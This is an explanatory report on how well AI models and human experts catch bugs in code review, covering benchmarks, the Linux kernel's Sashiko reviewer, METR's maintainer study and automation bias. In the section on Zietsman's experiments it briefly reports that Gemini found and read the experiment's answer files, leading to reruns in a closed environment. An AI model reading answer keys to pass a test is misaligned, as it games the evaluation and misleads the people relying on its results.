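Many tests credit AI reviewers only for finding problems that human reviewers raised. CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, instead uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

In half of the public tasks, human reviewers caught the bug before the project merged the change into its main code. To find such bugs, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from 304,601 merged changes. They removed bot comments and comments that developers had rejected, sampled 90 threads per project, and had a language model discard anything not about a bug, such as remarks on naming. That left 865 bugs.

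In the other half, the bug got past review and was reported and fixed later. The researchers traced the lines altered by the fix to the earlier change that had last modified them. This method can wrongly identify a change that only tidied the code, so Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the earlier change had introduced the bug. After further filtering, 689 bugs remained. The benchmark uses 500 tasks of each kind. The researchers examined 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

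The agent being tested gets the repository as it stood before the change, without any later history, and is not told that the change contains a bug. Three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then decide by majority vote whether a finding describes the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' labels on 40 reviews.

The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent's first five findings include the known bug, which measures recall. Precision was not measured. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and nobody checked whether those that did not match the known bug were genuine.

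### Recall by model

| Model | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 5.8–6.8 | $2.55–3.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.7–2.8 | $1.54–1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 2.7–3.6 | $1.50–2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 2.8–3.5 | $0.51–0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.1–2.5 | $0.99–1.44 |
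| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.6–3.2 | $0.21–0.26 |

The best average score across both kinds of bug rose from 47.7 per cent with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9 per cent with Opus 5 in July. Most of the gain came from bugs that human reviewers had missed, where recall rose from 36.4 to 64.2 per cent.

Part of Opus 5's lead comes from listing more findings. Opus 4.8 rarely listed as many as five, and when only the first finding is counted, the two models are close: Opus 5 caught 48.3 per cent of the bugs that humans caught before merging, and Opus 4.8 caught 45.6 per cent. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive list, Opus 4.8's score rose to 75.5 per cent on those bugs and to 52.6 per cent on the bugs that humans missed and that were found after merging. This closed more than half of the gap to Opus 5's original score on the bugs humans caught, but only a third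 of the gap on the bugs they missed. The same request made little difference to Opus 5.

### Large changes and distant causes

The researchers also estimated how each feature of a change or bug affects an agent's chance of catching the bug when the other features stay the same. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a catch by 0.59. An agent that would catch a bug 70 per cent of the time in a medium-sized change would catch it about 58 per cent of the time in the larger one. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed source code, tests and configuration, and in changes meant to fix another bug, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works. The programming language and the overall size of the project had no measurable effect.

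Whether a bug was apparent from the diff alone mattered even more. Some bugs can be found only by knowing the project, reading other files, or running the program. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff, enough to raise a 60 per cent chance to about 80 per cent.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the frontier models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs and wrote a finding about that file in 80.2 per cent, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2 per cent. Opus 5 identified it in 75 per cent.

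The author's words sometimes misled the models. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code didn't do what a code comment and the change's description both said it should, yet every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and looked for departures from it elsewhere in the file.

Performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on the private repositories. There, 22.8 per cent of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent in the public tasks, but this difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the private code also requires specialist knowledge that was not in the models' training data. The public scores may also be inflated, since the public tasks go back to 2015 and the models could have trained on the fixes. A company with a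 large private codebase is therefore likely to get lower recall than the table shows.

Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, had similar trouble with unstated project rules in Wynter's experiment.

### Which bugs humans and agents catch

Human reviewers did relatively better on maintainability, where their odds of catching a problem were 2.7 times the agents'. They did worse on severe bugs (0.45 times the agents' odds) and reliability bugs (0.59 times). Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are more tireless in checking code for subtle but critical faults, while people do more to keep a project easy to maintain.

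The benchmark's method of collecting bugs may exaggerate this contrast. It counts a bug as a human catch if a reviewer raised it before merging, and as a human miss if somebody reported it afterwards. Users report crashes, but they rarely report that a calculation appears in three places. Maintainability problems that reviewers missed are therefore less likely to enter the benchmark, which makes human reviewers look better at catching them than they are. Severe bugs that escape review are usually found later, so the human misses among them are easier to count.

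The benchmark also includes equal numbers of bugs that humans caught and missed, which sets overall human recall at 50 per cent. Opus 5's recall of 71.9 per cent is therefore not evidence that it is a better reviewer than a person, but its catches and the human ones together cover 82.1 per cent of the bugs.

### Bugs that had already passed human review

The largest public test on such bugs comes from the Linux kernel. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review, rather than writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Google built Sashiko to ease that limit. It reviews every change sent to the kernel's main mailing list, in several stages that make the model examine the change from different angles.

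Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often name the change that introduced it, so the test could have Sashiko review that change. Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53 per cent of the bugs in March 2026, up from just over 30 per cent a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the improvement to better models, a better review procedure, and prompts written for particular parts of the kernel. He thinks nobody could find some of the remaining bugs, such as obscure build failures, by reading the code.

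Sashiko would have caught about half of the 1,000 bugs in the test, all of which human reviewers had missed. This is valuable, but the test left out every bug the reviewers had caught, so it does not show how Sashiko compares with them overall. Sashiko's documentation nevertheless describes the result as "in some sense" already above the human level, because the reviewers had caught none of these bugs. The result is close to the 45 to 49 per cent that most of CRBugBench's mid-2026 models reached on bugs found after merging, and below Opus 5's 64.2 per cent.

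### Conventions that the code does not reveal

Zietsman's March 2026 experiments isolate the bugs that are hardest to see in a diff, those in code that is wrong only because of a rule from another field. They also show that a hint can easily change the result.

In Zietsman's first experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. In the second, each function broke a convention from finance, tax or aviation. At first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman replaced those comments with neutral descriptions, Claude still caught three of the five bugs in every run, because the code contained other clues. It caught a fourth, an error involving start-up shares, in four of five runs, and missed the fifth, an interest-rate error, every time.

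The interest-rate bug shows why. Halfway between rates of 2 and 4 per cent, a straight line gives 3 per cent, while the logarithmic method that bond markets use gives about 2.83. Both methods are ordinary code, and neither result looks odd. In all five runs, Claude approved the code's interpolation method and questioned whether the input would arrive sorted, a plausible concern but unrelated to the bug.

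Four reviewers then examined five further functions, five times each:

| Rule that the function breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Where one "gas day" ends and the next begins | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Codes for the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
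| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity billing | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line that happened to hint at it. In an early session, Gemini found the experiment's answer files on the computer and read them, so Zietsman repeated its runs in a closed environment.

The experiments are too small to show how often AI reviewers miss domain errors in real code, but they show that a reviewer can miss the same error every time. Rerunning that reviewer does not help, but another model may have learned the rule, as Gemini had for the fuel reserves. If no model has, as with the diagnosis codes, someone has to supply it.

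### Correlated misses and when a second model helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of bugs. If their misses are independent, both will overlook only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing and 30 per cent still escape. For a miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between the reviewers' misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

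With a correlation of 0.5, that is 19.5 per cent, more than twice the share under independence.

An AI reviewer is most likely to miss an error in code that the same model wrote, because the model may misread the requirement in the same way twice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found 928 discussions up to November 2025 in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94 per cent of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

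OpenAI's code generator and reviewer also share the same underlying model. To check whether this weakens the review, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often code authors made changes after a comment from the reviewer. The rate was 46 per cent for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53 per cent for code written by people. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective. But this comparison cannot detect blind spots that the reviewer shares with the generator, because the reviewer doesn't comment on problems it misses. A separate test on known bugs is more informative. The reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the difference grew when it had less time to reason. However, the bugs in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find.

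CRBugBench more directly tests the effect of additional reviewers. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol reviewing each change alone with set-ups in which another agent merges several independent reviews into one list.

| Set-up | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| One review with a request for a comprehensive list | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36–1.81 |
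| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14–7.48 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57–6.91 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 53.6% | $8.07–11.47 |

Three reviews that each catch 49 per cent of bugs would together catch about 87 per cent if their misses were independent. The merged list caught 53.6 per cent. Merging probably dropped some genuine findings, since the combined lists were hardly longer than a single review, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the reviews mostly missed the same bugs. Using different models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) helped no more than repeating one. The cheapest improvement was to ask for a longer list.

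A weaker second model adds even less on ordinary bugs. Opus 5 missed very few bugs that another model had caught, at most 1.2 per cent, so an older reviewer running alongside it would have found almost no additional bugs on this benchmark. A second model is most useful when it has information the first lacks, and a written requirement can supply that information more reliably.

### Why reviewers reject correct code

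AI reviewers also report bugs that do not exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked them to judge whether the code met the requirement without running anything.

When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. When it also had to explain its answer, it rejected 58.5 per cent, and when it had to propose a repair as well, it rejected 73.2 per cent, but it accepted almost no faulty code. The rejection rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, rose much less, from 26.2 to 36.0 per cent. In nearly half of the wrong rejections across all five models, the explanation cited a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another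 14 per cent, it cited a requirement that was not in the problem.

The study's exact rates are out of date, and a reviewer that can run code can test whether the problems it suspects are real. But the study also helps explain why asking for more findings worked well in CRBugBench. This request makes a model more likely to report problems. In a ranked list, most of the doubtful findings end up near the bottom, where they do little harm. When the model has to give a yes-or-no verdict instead, the same tendency leads to more rejections.

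Jin and Chen propose checking a model's review by running the original code and the model's repaired version on the same tests. If the original passes, the model has not demonstrated a fault, although the tests may be too limited to reveal one.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI deliberately accepts lower recall to avoid false alarms, because developers stop reading a noisy reviewer. Engineers at the software company Datadog ignored earlier AI review tools for this reason, according to OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues treat a comment as worth making when this quantity is positive:

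P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves the gym's developer 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If 60 per cent of comments are correct, the developer saves an average of 9 minutes per comment (18 − 5 − 4). If only 15 per cent are correct, the developer loses an average of 9 minutes per comment (4.5 − 5 − 8.5).

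Kernel developers disagree about which of these cases describes Sashiko. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management code, puts its hit rate at about 60 per cent. Another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objects that this figure counts reviews rather than comments. *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, May 2026) puts false positives at roughly 80 to 90 per cent, but another developer in the same discussion trusted Sashiko's feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

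These figures can all be true of the same tool. If Sashiko writes ten reviews of five comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug, its hit rate is 60 per cent per review but 12 per cent per comment. Experiences also differ because some parts of the kernel have much better prompts than others. The reported rates are all developers' estimates, and Gushchin acknowledged at the launch that false positives were much harder to measure than recall.

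Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that by October 2026, kernel developers were running several frontier models on each change to weed out invented findings. Pooling every model's findings catches more bugs but adds false alarms, while keeping only the findings that several models support reduces false alarms but misses more bugs. A vote would have discarded Gemini's correct finding about fuel reserves, since the other three reviewers disagreed.

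### Adoption is not correctness

Developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6 per cent of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of human reviewers', according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which uses data up to November 2025. The agents made far more suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group.

The study counts a suggestion as adopted if the developer later changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the project merged the result. A suggestion does not count as adopted if the developer agrees that there is a bug but fixes it another way. This happened with 24.0 per cent of a sample of 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted. Another 28.7 per cent were incorrect, and 16.4 per cent were unnecessary. The sample came from suggestions that had received a reply, and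 most AI comments never receive one, so these figures do not give an error rate for all AI comments.

Developers can also adopt a bad suggestion. Adopted AI suggestions added more code on average than human ones and made the code slightly more complex. Human reviewers can often hold up a change until its author responds, which gives them an advantage whether or not they are right.

The companies' own figures look much better, partly because they use looser measures. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that authors change the code after 52.7 per cent of its reviewer's comments, counting any change that addresses the comment, not only the suggested one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after it introduced its reviewer. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become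 a bottleneck’* reports that the tool commented on 84 per cent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and on 31 per cent of those under 50 lines.

InfoQ (2026) also reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. The real share is probably higher, because an engineer who ignores a wrong comment does not mark it. None of these numbers measures how many bugs the reviewers missed. The closest evidence comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a bug fix afterwards, but do not say how many fewer.

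## Domain experts reviewing code

An expert reviewing a code change can draw on knowledge that isn't in the change itself. Suppose the gym's coding agent, while tidying the billing program, removes the program's two-day wait before retrying a failed card payment. The code gets shorter and every test still passes. The company's developer rejects the edit anyway, because they remember a month when the bank confirmed some payments a day late and the program charged 60 members twice.

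Besides this piece of the project's history, the developer knows that the retry is meant to keep members from losing their membership over an expired card. The developer also knows the unwritten convention that every program in the company stores amounts in whole pence. Likely future use matters too, because a tax rate copied into three functions is a bigger problem than it looks if the company plans to open gyms abroad next year.

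*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of developers traced incorrect comments from AI reviewers to a lack of implicit project knowledge, and 28 per cent to missing information from code or documents outside the change. Yang and colleagues similarly found that review agents do worse on bugs that need project context.

Part of the expert's advantage disappears once somebody writes the knowledge down. In the same survey, 46 per cent of developers gave their AI reviewer access to more code or documentation, and 25 per cent added feedback from human reviews to its instructions. If the gym's developer puts a comment next to the two-day wait, the next AI reviewer can read it. But people often don't notice that a rule is unwritten until a change breaks it.

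### METR's study of project maintainers

In March 2026, METR published the most direct measurement of what experts object to in code that passes its tests. It had four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written changes to their own projects and say whether they would merge each one. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

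The changes were attempts at 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a given change. For the main results, it sent them only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected the rest. A small check supported this assumption, as the maintainers found an acceptable change in only one of 27 tasks where the tests had rejected a model's work.

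METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would merge only 68 per cent of them. On average, they judged the human changes to be 90 per cent of the way to something they would merge, so many of the rejections must have concerned finishing touches rather than faults. METR takes this as a sign that the final decision to merge is partly a matter of taste.

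To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70 per cent of tasks and maintainers would merge its work on 34 per cent. The adjusted merge rate is 34/0.68, or 50 per cent, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 36 percentage points to 20. Across the five real models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

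The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, a single person's standards may explain much of that spread. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. It was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer's approval. METR considers the exact lengths unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are short.

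### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without resolving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

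A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, breaks the objections down further. METR's own staff, not maintainers, examined 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two open-source projects. None was ready to merge. Four of them passed every test that the human author of the original change had written, and these four still had plenty wrong with them:

| Problem | Changes affected, out of the four that passed |
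|---|---|
| Too few tests of their own | 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Wrong core behaviour | 1 |

The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a change acceptable, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work.

Much of this hardly requires an expert. A formatting tool finds formatting errors in seconds, and a coverage tool shows which lines have no tests. In the March study, however, the maintainers had no such tools, because METR had put the changes into old versions of the projects where the automatic checks no longer ran. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed a test-based grader but could not run the tests themselves. Some rejections may therefore reflect caution, or faults that the usual checks would have flagged before review. But METR also asked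 the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient in that respect.

The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor whose change needs work normally gets comments and tries again. METR expects that feedback or better prompts could fix many of the problems. None of the models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap describes agents from 2024 and 2025. It is hard to guess from the study whether the gap has since closed. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were leading the field when released.

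Nobody confirmed that the rejected changes contained errors, and the same maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code that their projects had been using for years, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer caught a fault. The study shows that passing tests falls well short of what maintainers want, but it can't show how many real faults they find or miss.

### Programmers judging assertions

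Knowing where the faults are makes it easier for researchers to measure how often programmers miss them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, with a description of what each should do and an AI-written assertion about its result. They had to decide whether each assertion was right, assuming the function worked.

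One function takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list, where 1 occurs twice, so it expects [1, 1] and stops a program that is working properly. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function, 92 per cent accepted it.

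Across all the functions, programmers accurately judged 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions and 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when their judgments were wrong.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions, 100 of which are wrong, and one such programmer reviews them all. The programmer rejects 49 of the wrong assertions and about 235 of the 900 correct ones, so the review has a precision of only 17 per cent. Reviewing all 1,000 assertions reduces the share that are wrong only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent of those that pass.

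Programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123. Explanations in plain English did not help. When an explanation left out part of the condition, programmers judged less accurately than when it was exact, and felt more confident than when they had no explanation. This casts doubt on the hope that an agent's summary will make its code easier to check, although GPT-3.5, a very old model, wrote the explanations.

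Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, but the experiment gave participants little chance to use expertise in this report's sense. The functions were self-contained exercises with no history, customers or unwritten rules, so the task was mainly careful reading. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging 50 assertions. They relied on intuition for twelve and got seven of those wrong, but made only four mistakes on the rest.

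The study has two limitations. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test the explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis, which makes that comparison exploratory. They also chose functions for which a model had produced a plausible wrong assertion, so programmers might do better on a random sample of a model's errors, some of which would be obvious.

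### Reviewing with an AI review in hand

An expert may see an AI reviewer's comments before writing their own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the expert's attention. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers with professional experience reviewed the programs, producing 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared the complete reviews themselves but presented them as machine-made.

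The developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those working alone, but both groups found a median of 50 per cent of the planted problems. The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, while GPT-4's other findings averaged 1.6. One of those findings was a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear. GPT-4 failed to notice that a converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

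GPT-4's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted problems on average. Developers working alone found half of the problems, so if those given GPT-4's reviews had kept all the problems in them and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71 per cent. Instead, they found almost none of the problems GPT-4 had missed. They tended to stay near the places it had marked, and so commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for the developers working alone.

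The AI review also saved no time, and neither did the perfect review, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With the perfect review, though, they kept virtually every planted problem. A newer AI reviewer with much higher recall would therefore raise the combined result, but a person who follows its comments would still find few of the problems it missed. The researchers suggest showing the AI review only after the expert has submitted comments. They did not test this order, but it would be easy to try.

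### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automatic aid replace one's own checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated it in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and others had only the instruments. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

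*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) applies the distinction to code. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a duplicated routine because the agent proposed it, and an error of omission by failing to notice a missing error handler. The developers in the GPT-4 experiment seem to have made mostly errors of omission, because they stopped looking where the AI review listed no problems.

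Spinellis adds that AI removes a safeguard that programmers rarely thought about, which is that they had to understand unfamiliar code before they could change it by hand. A person can approve an agent's change without that understanding, and nothing in the process shows whether they have it. AI-written code also tends to look plausible when it is wrong. Human mistakes come from many sources, such as a lapse of memory or a misapplied rule, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of spotting them. Spinellis bases these points on reasoning from psychology, not on an experiment with code.

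### Rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Searchers who rarely find anything give up sooner and get into the habit of answering "no".

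If code review works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as coding agents make fewer of them. A reviewer who has approved 80 good changes in a row has less reason to read the next one carefully than a reviewer who finds a fault in every second change. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, half of the assertions were wrong, and participants still missed half of the wrong ones. The miss rate could be higher in everyday work, where errors are less common. This prediction extrapolates from looking at pictures to reading programs, which involves much more reasoning, and the size of any effect in code review is unknown.

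### The effect of a label

People don't always favour the machine. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and analysed the answers of 93 of them, including all the professionals. Each participant chose the better of two repairs for each of four real security flaws. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one repair in each pair and a language model the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the repairs.

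Participants switched to the other repair in 17.2 per cent of cases when the one they had chosen was labelled as written by a model, and in 6.5 per cent when it was labelled as written by a person. The students account for the whole difference, switching in 19.0 per cent of cases under the model label and 6.3 per cent under the human label. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but this sample is too small to rule out a moderate bias.

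Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since both repairs in each pair passed the relevant tests. But the code had not changed, so some students were judging the author. In 36 of the 101 written answers that mentioned the label, participants said it had not affected their decision.

This distrust is compatible with the automation bias in the GPT-4 experiment. Labelling the author as human or machine invites people to compare the two, and some trust the human more. A list of AI comments offers no human alternative and mainly affects where people look. A team that wants unbiased judgements of a change can sensibly hide the author's identity, as METR did, but in daily work this would also hide whom to ask about the code.

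### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In these experiments, an expert always looked at the code. In practice, expert review often leaves no record and may not happen at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects where the data included both.

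| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The table gives shares of all pull requests, while Duma and colleagues mostly give shares of the reviewed ones. They report that people and AI both took part in 40.34 per cent of the reviewed agent-written pull requests, but this is a misprint, as their counts (4,034 out of 12,975) give 31.1 per cent.

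The 61.4 per cent of pull requests with no recorded review reflects the projects more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the agent-written ones were slightly more likely to have a recorded review. People took part about equally often, in 30.1 per cent of agent-written and 30.8 per cent of human-written pull requests. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so some pull requests with no recorded review may still have been read.

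The content of the human comments differed more. On agent-written pull requests in these projects, 25.9 per cent of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6 per cent on human-written ones. The remaining comments include both careful criticism and one-word approvals, which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate, so the share of agent-written code that an expert has actually examined is unknown.

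Reviewers appear to be selective about which AI-assisted changes they review. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and few treated AI authorship as a reason to reject a change outright. They were willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, they tended to postpone or reject the change, because they would have had to supply the missing explanation themselves. At the gym, the developer might ask the agent's user why the two-day wait had to be removed, and lose interest if nobody could answer.

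Many large projects with written rules about AI require a person to take responsibility. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. It found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed them and 74 per cent required human involvement.

### The case for ending human code review

If experts miss half of the errors in a short assertion and often leave no trace of having looked, a project might reasonably ask why it should wait for them. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that it shouldn't. The paper presents no new data. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

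1. Code review serves four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.
2. Coding agents can serve every one of these goals at least as well as people, at lower cost and higher speed.
3. Requiring people to approve agent-written code gives no real assurance and creates a bottleneck.
4. The few defects that only people would catch no longer justify the cost of human review.
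5. Therefore projects should stop requiring human review of routine changes.

The list of goals comes from earlier research at Microsoft and is uncontroversial. The claim that agents can serve all of them is strongest for finding defects. Monperrus supports it mainly with review models from 2022 and 2023 and with SWE-bench scores, which METR's study shows are far from maintainers' judgements. The CRBugBench results from mid-2026 are better evidence, because Claude Opus 5 caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, though it missed some that people had caught.

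The claim is plausible for style wherever somebody has written the standard down. To share knowledge, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and summaries whenever a change is merged. But in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, incomplete explanations made programmers more confident and less accurate. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also worry that a team that hands review to agents will gradually lose the ability to check them, because people learn to review by reviewing. This is opinion, not a measured result. Monperrus concedes that informal conversation would suffer and recommends pair programming and mentoring in its place. Monperrus gives no separate argument that the claim holds for team awareness.

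Some evidence supports the claim that human approval gives no real assurance. Monperrus says that people approve agent-written code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper cited for this is from 2015, before coding agents, but the newer experiments fit the description fairly well. However, METR's maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, so they were not simply approving whatever passed. Their conditions were unusual, since they were paid hourly and earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Experts can therefore scrutinise AI-written code when they have the time and a reason to, but this result doesn't show whether they do so at the end of a long queue.

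Human review is also a bottleneck, because agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The shortage of reviewers is a reason to choose carefully what they read, but it doesn't show that their reading is worthless.

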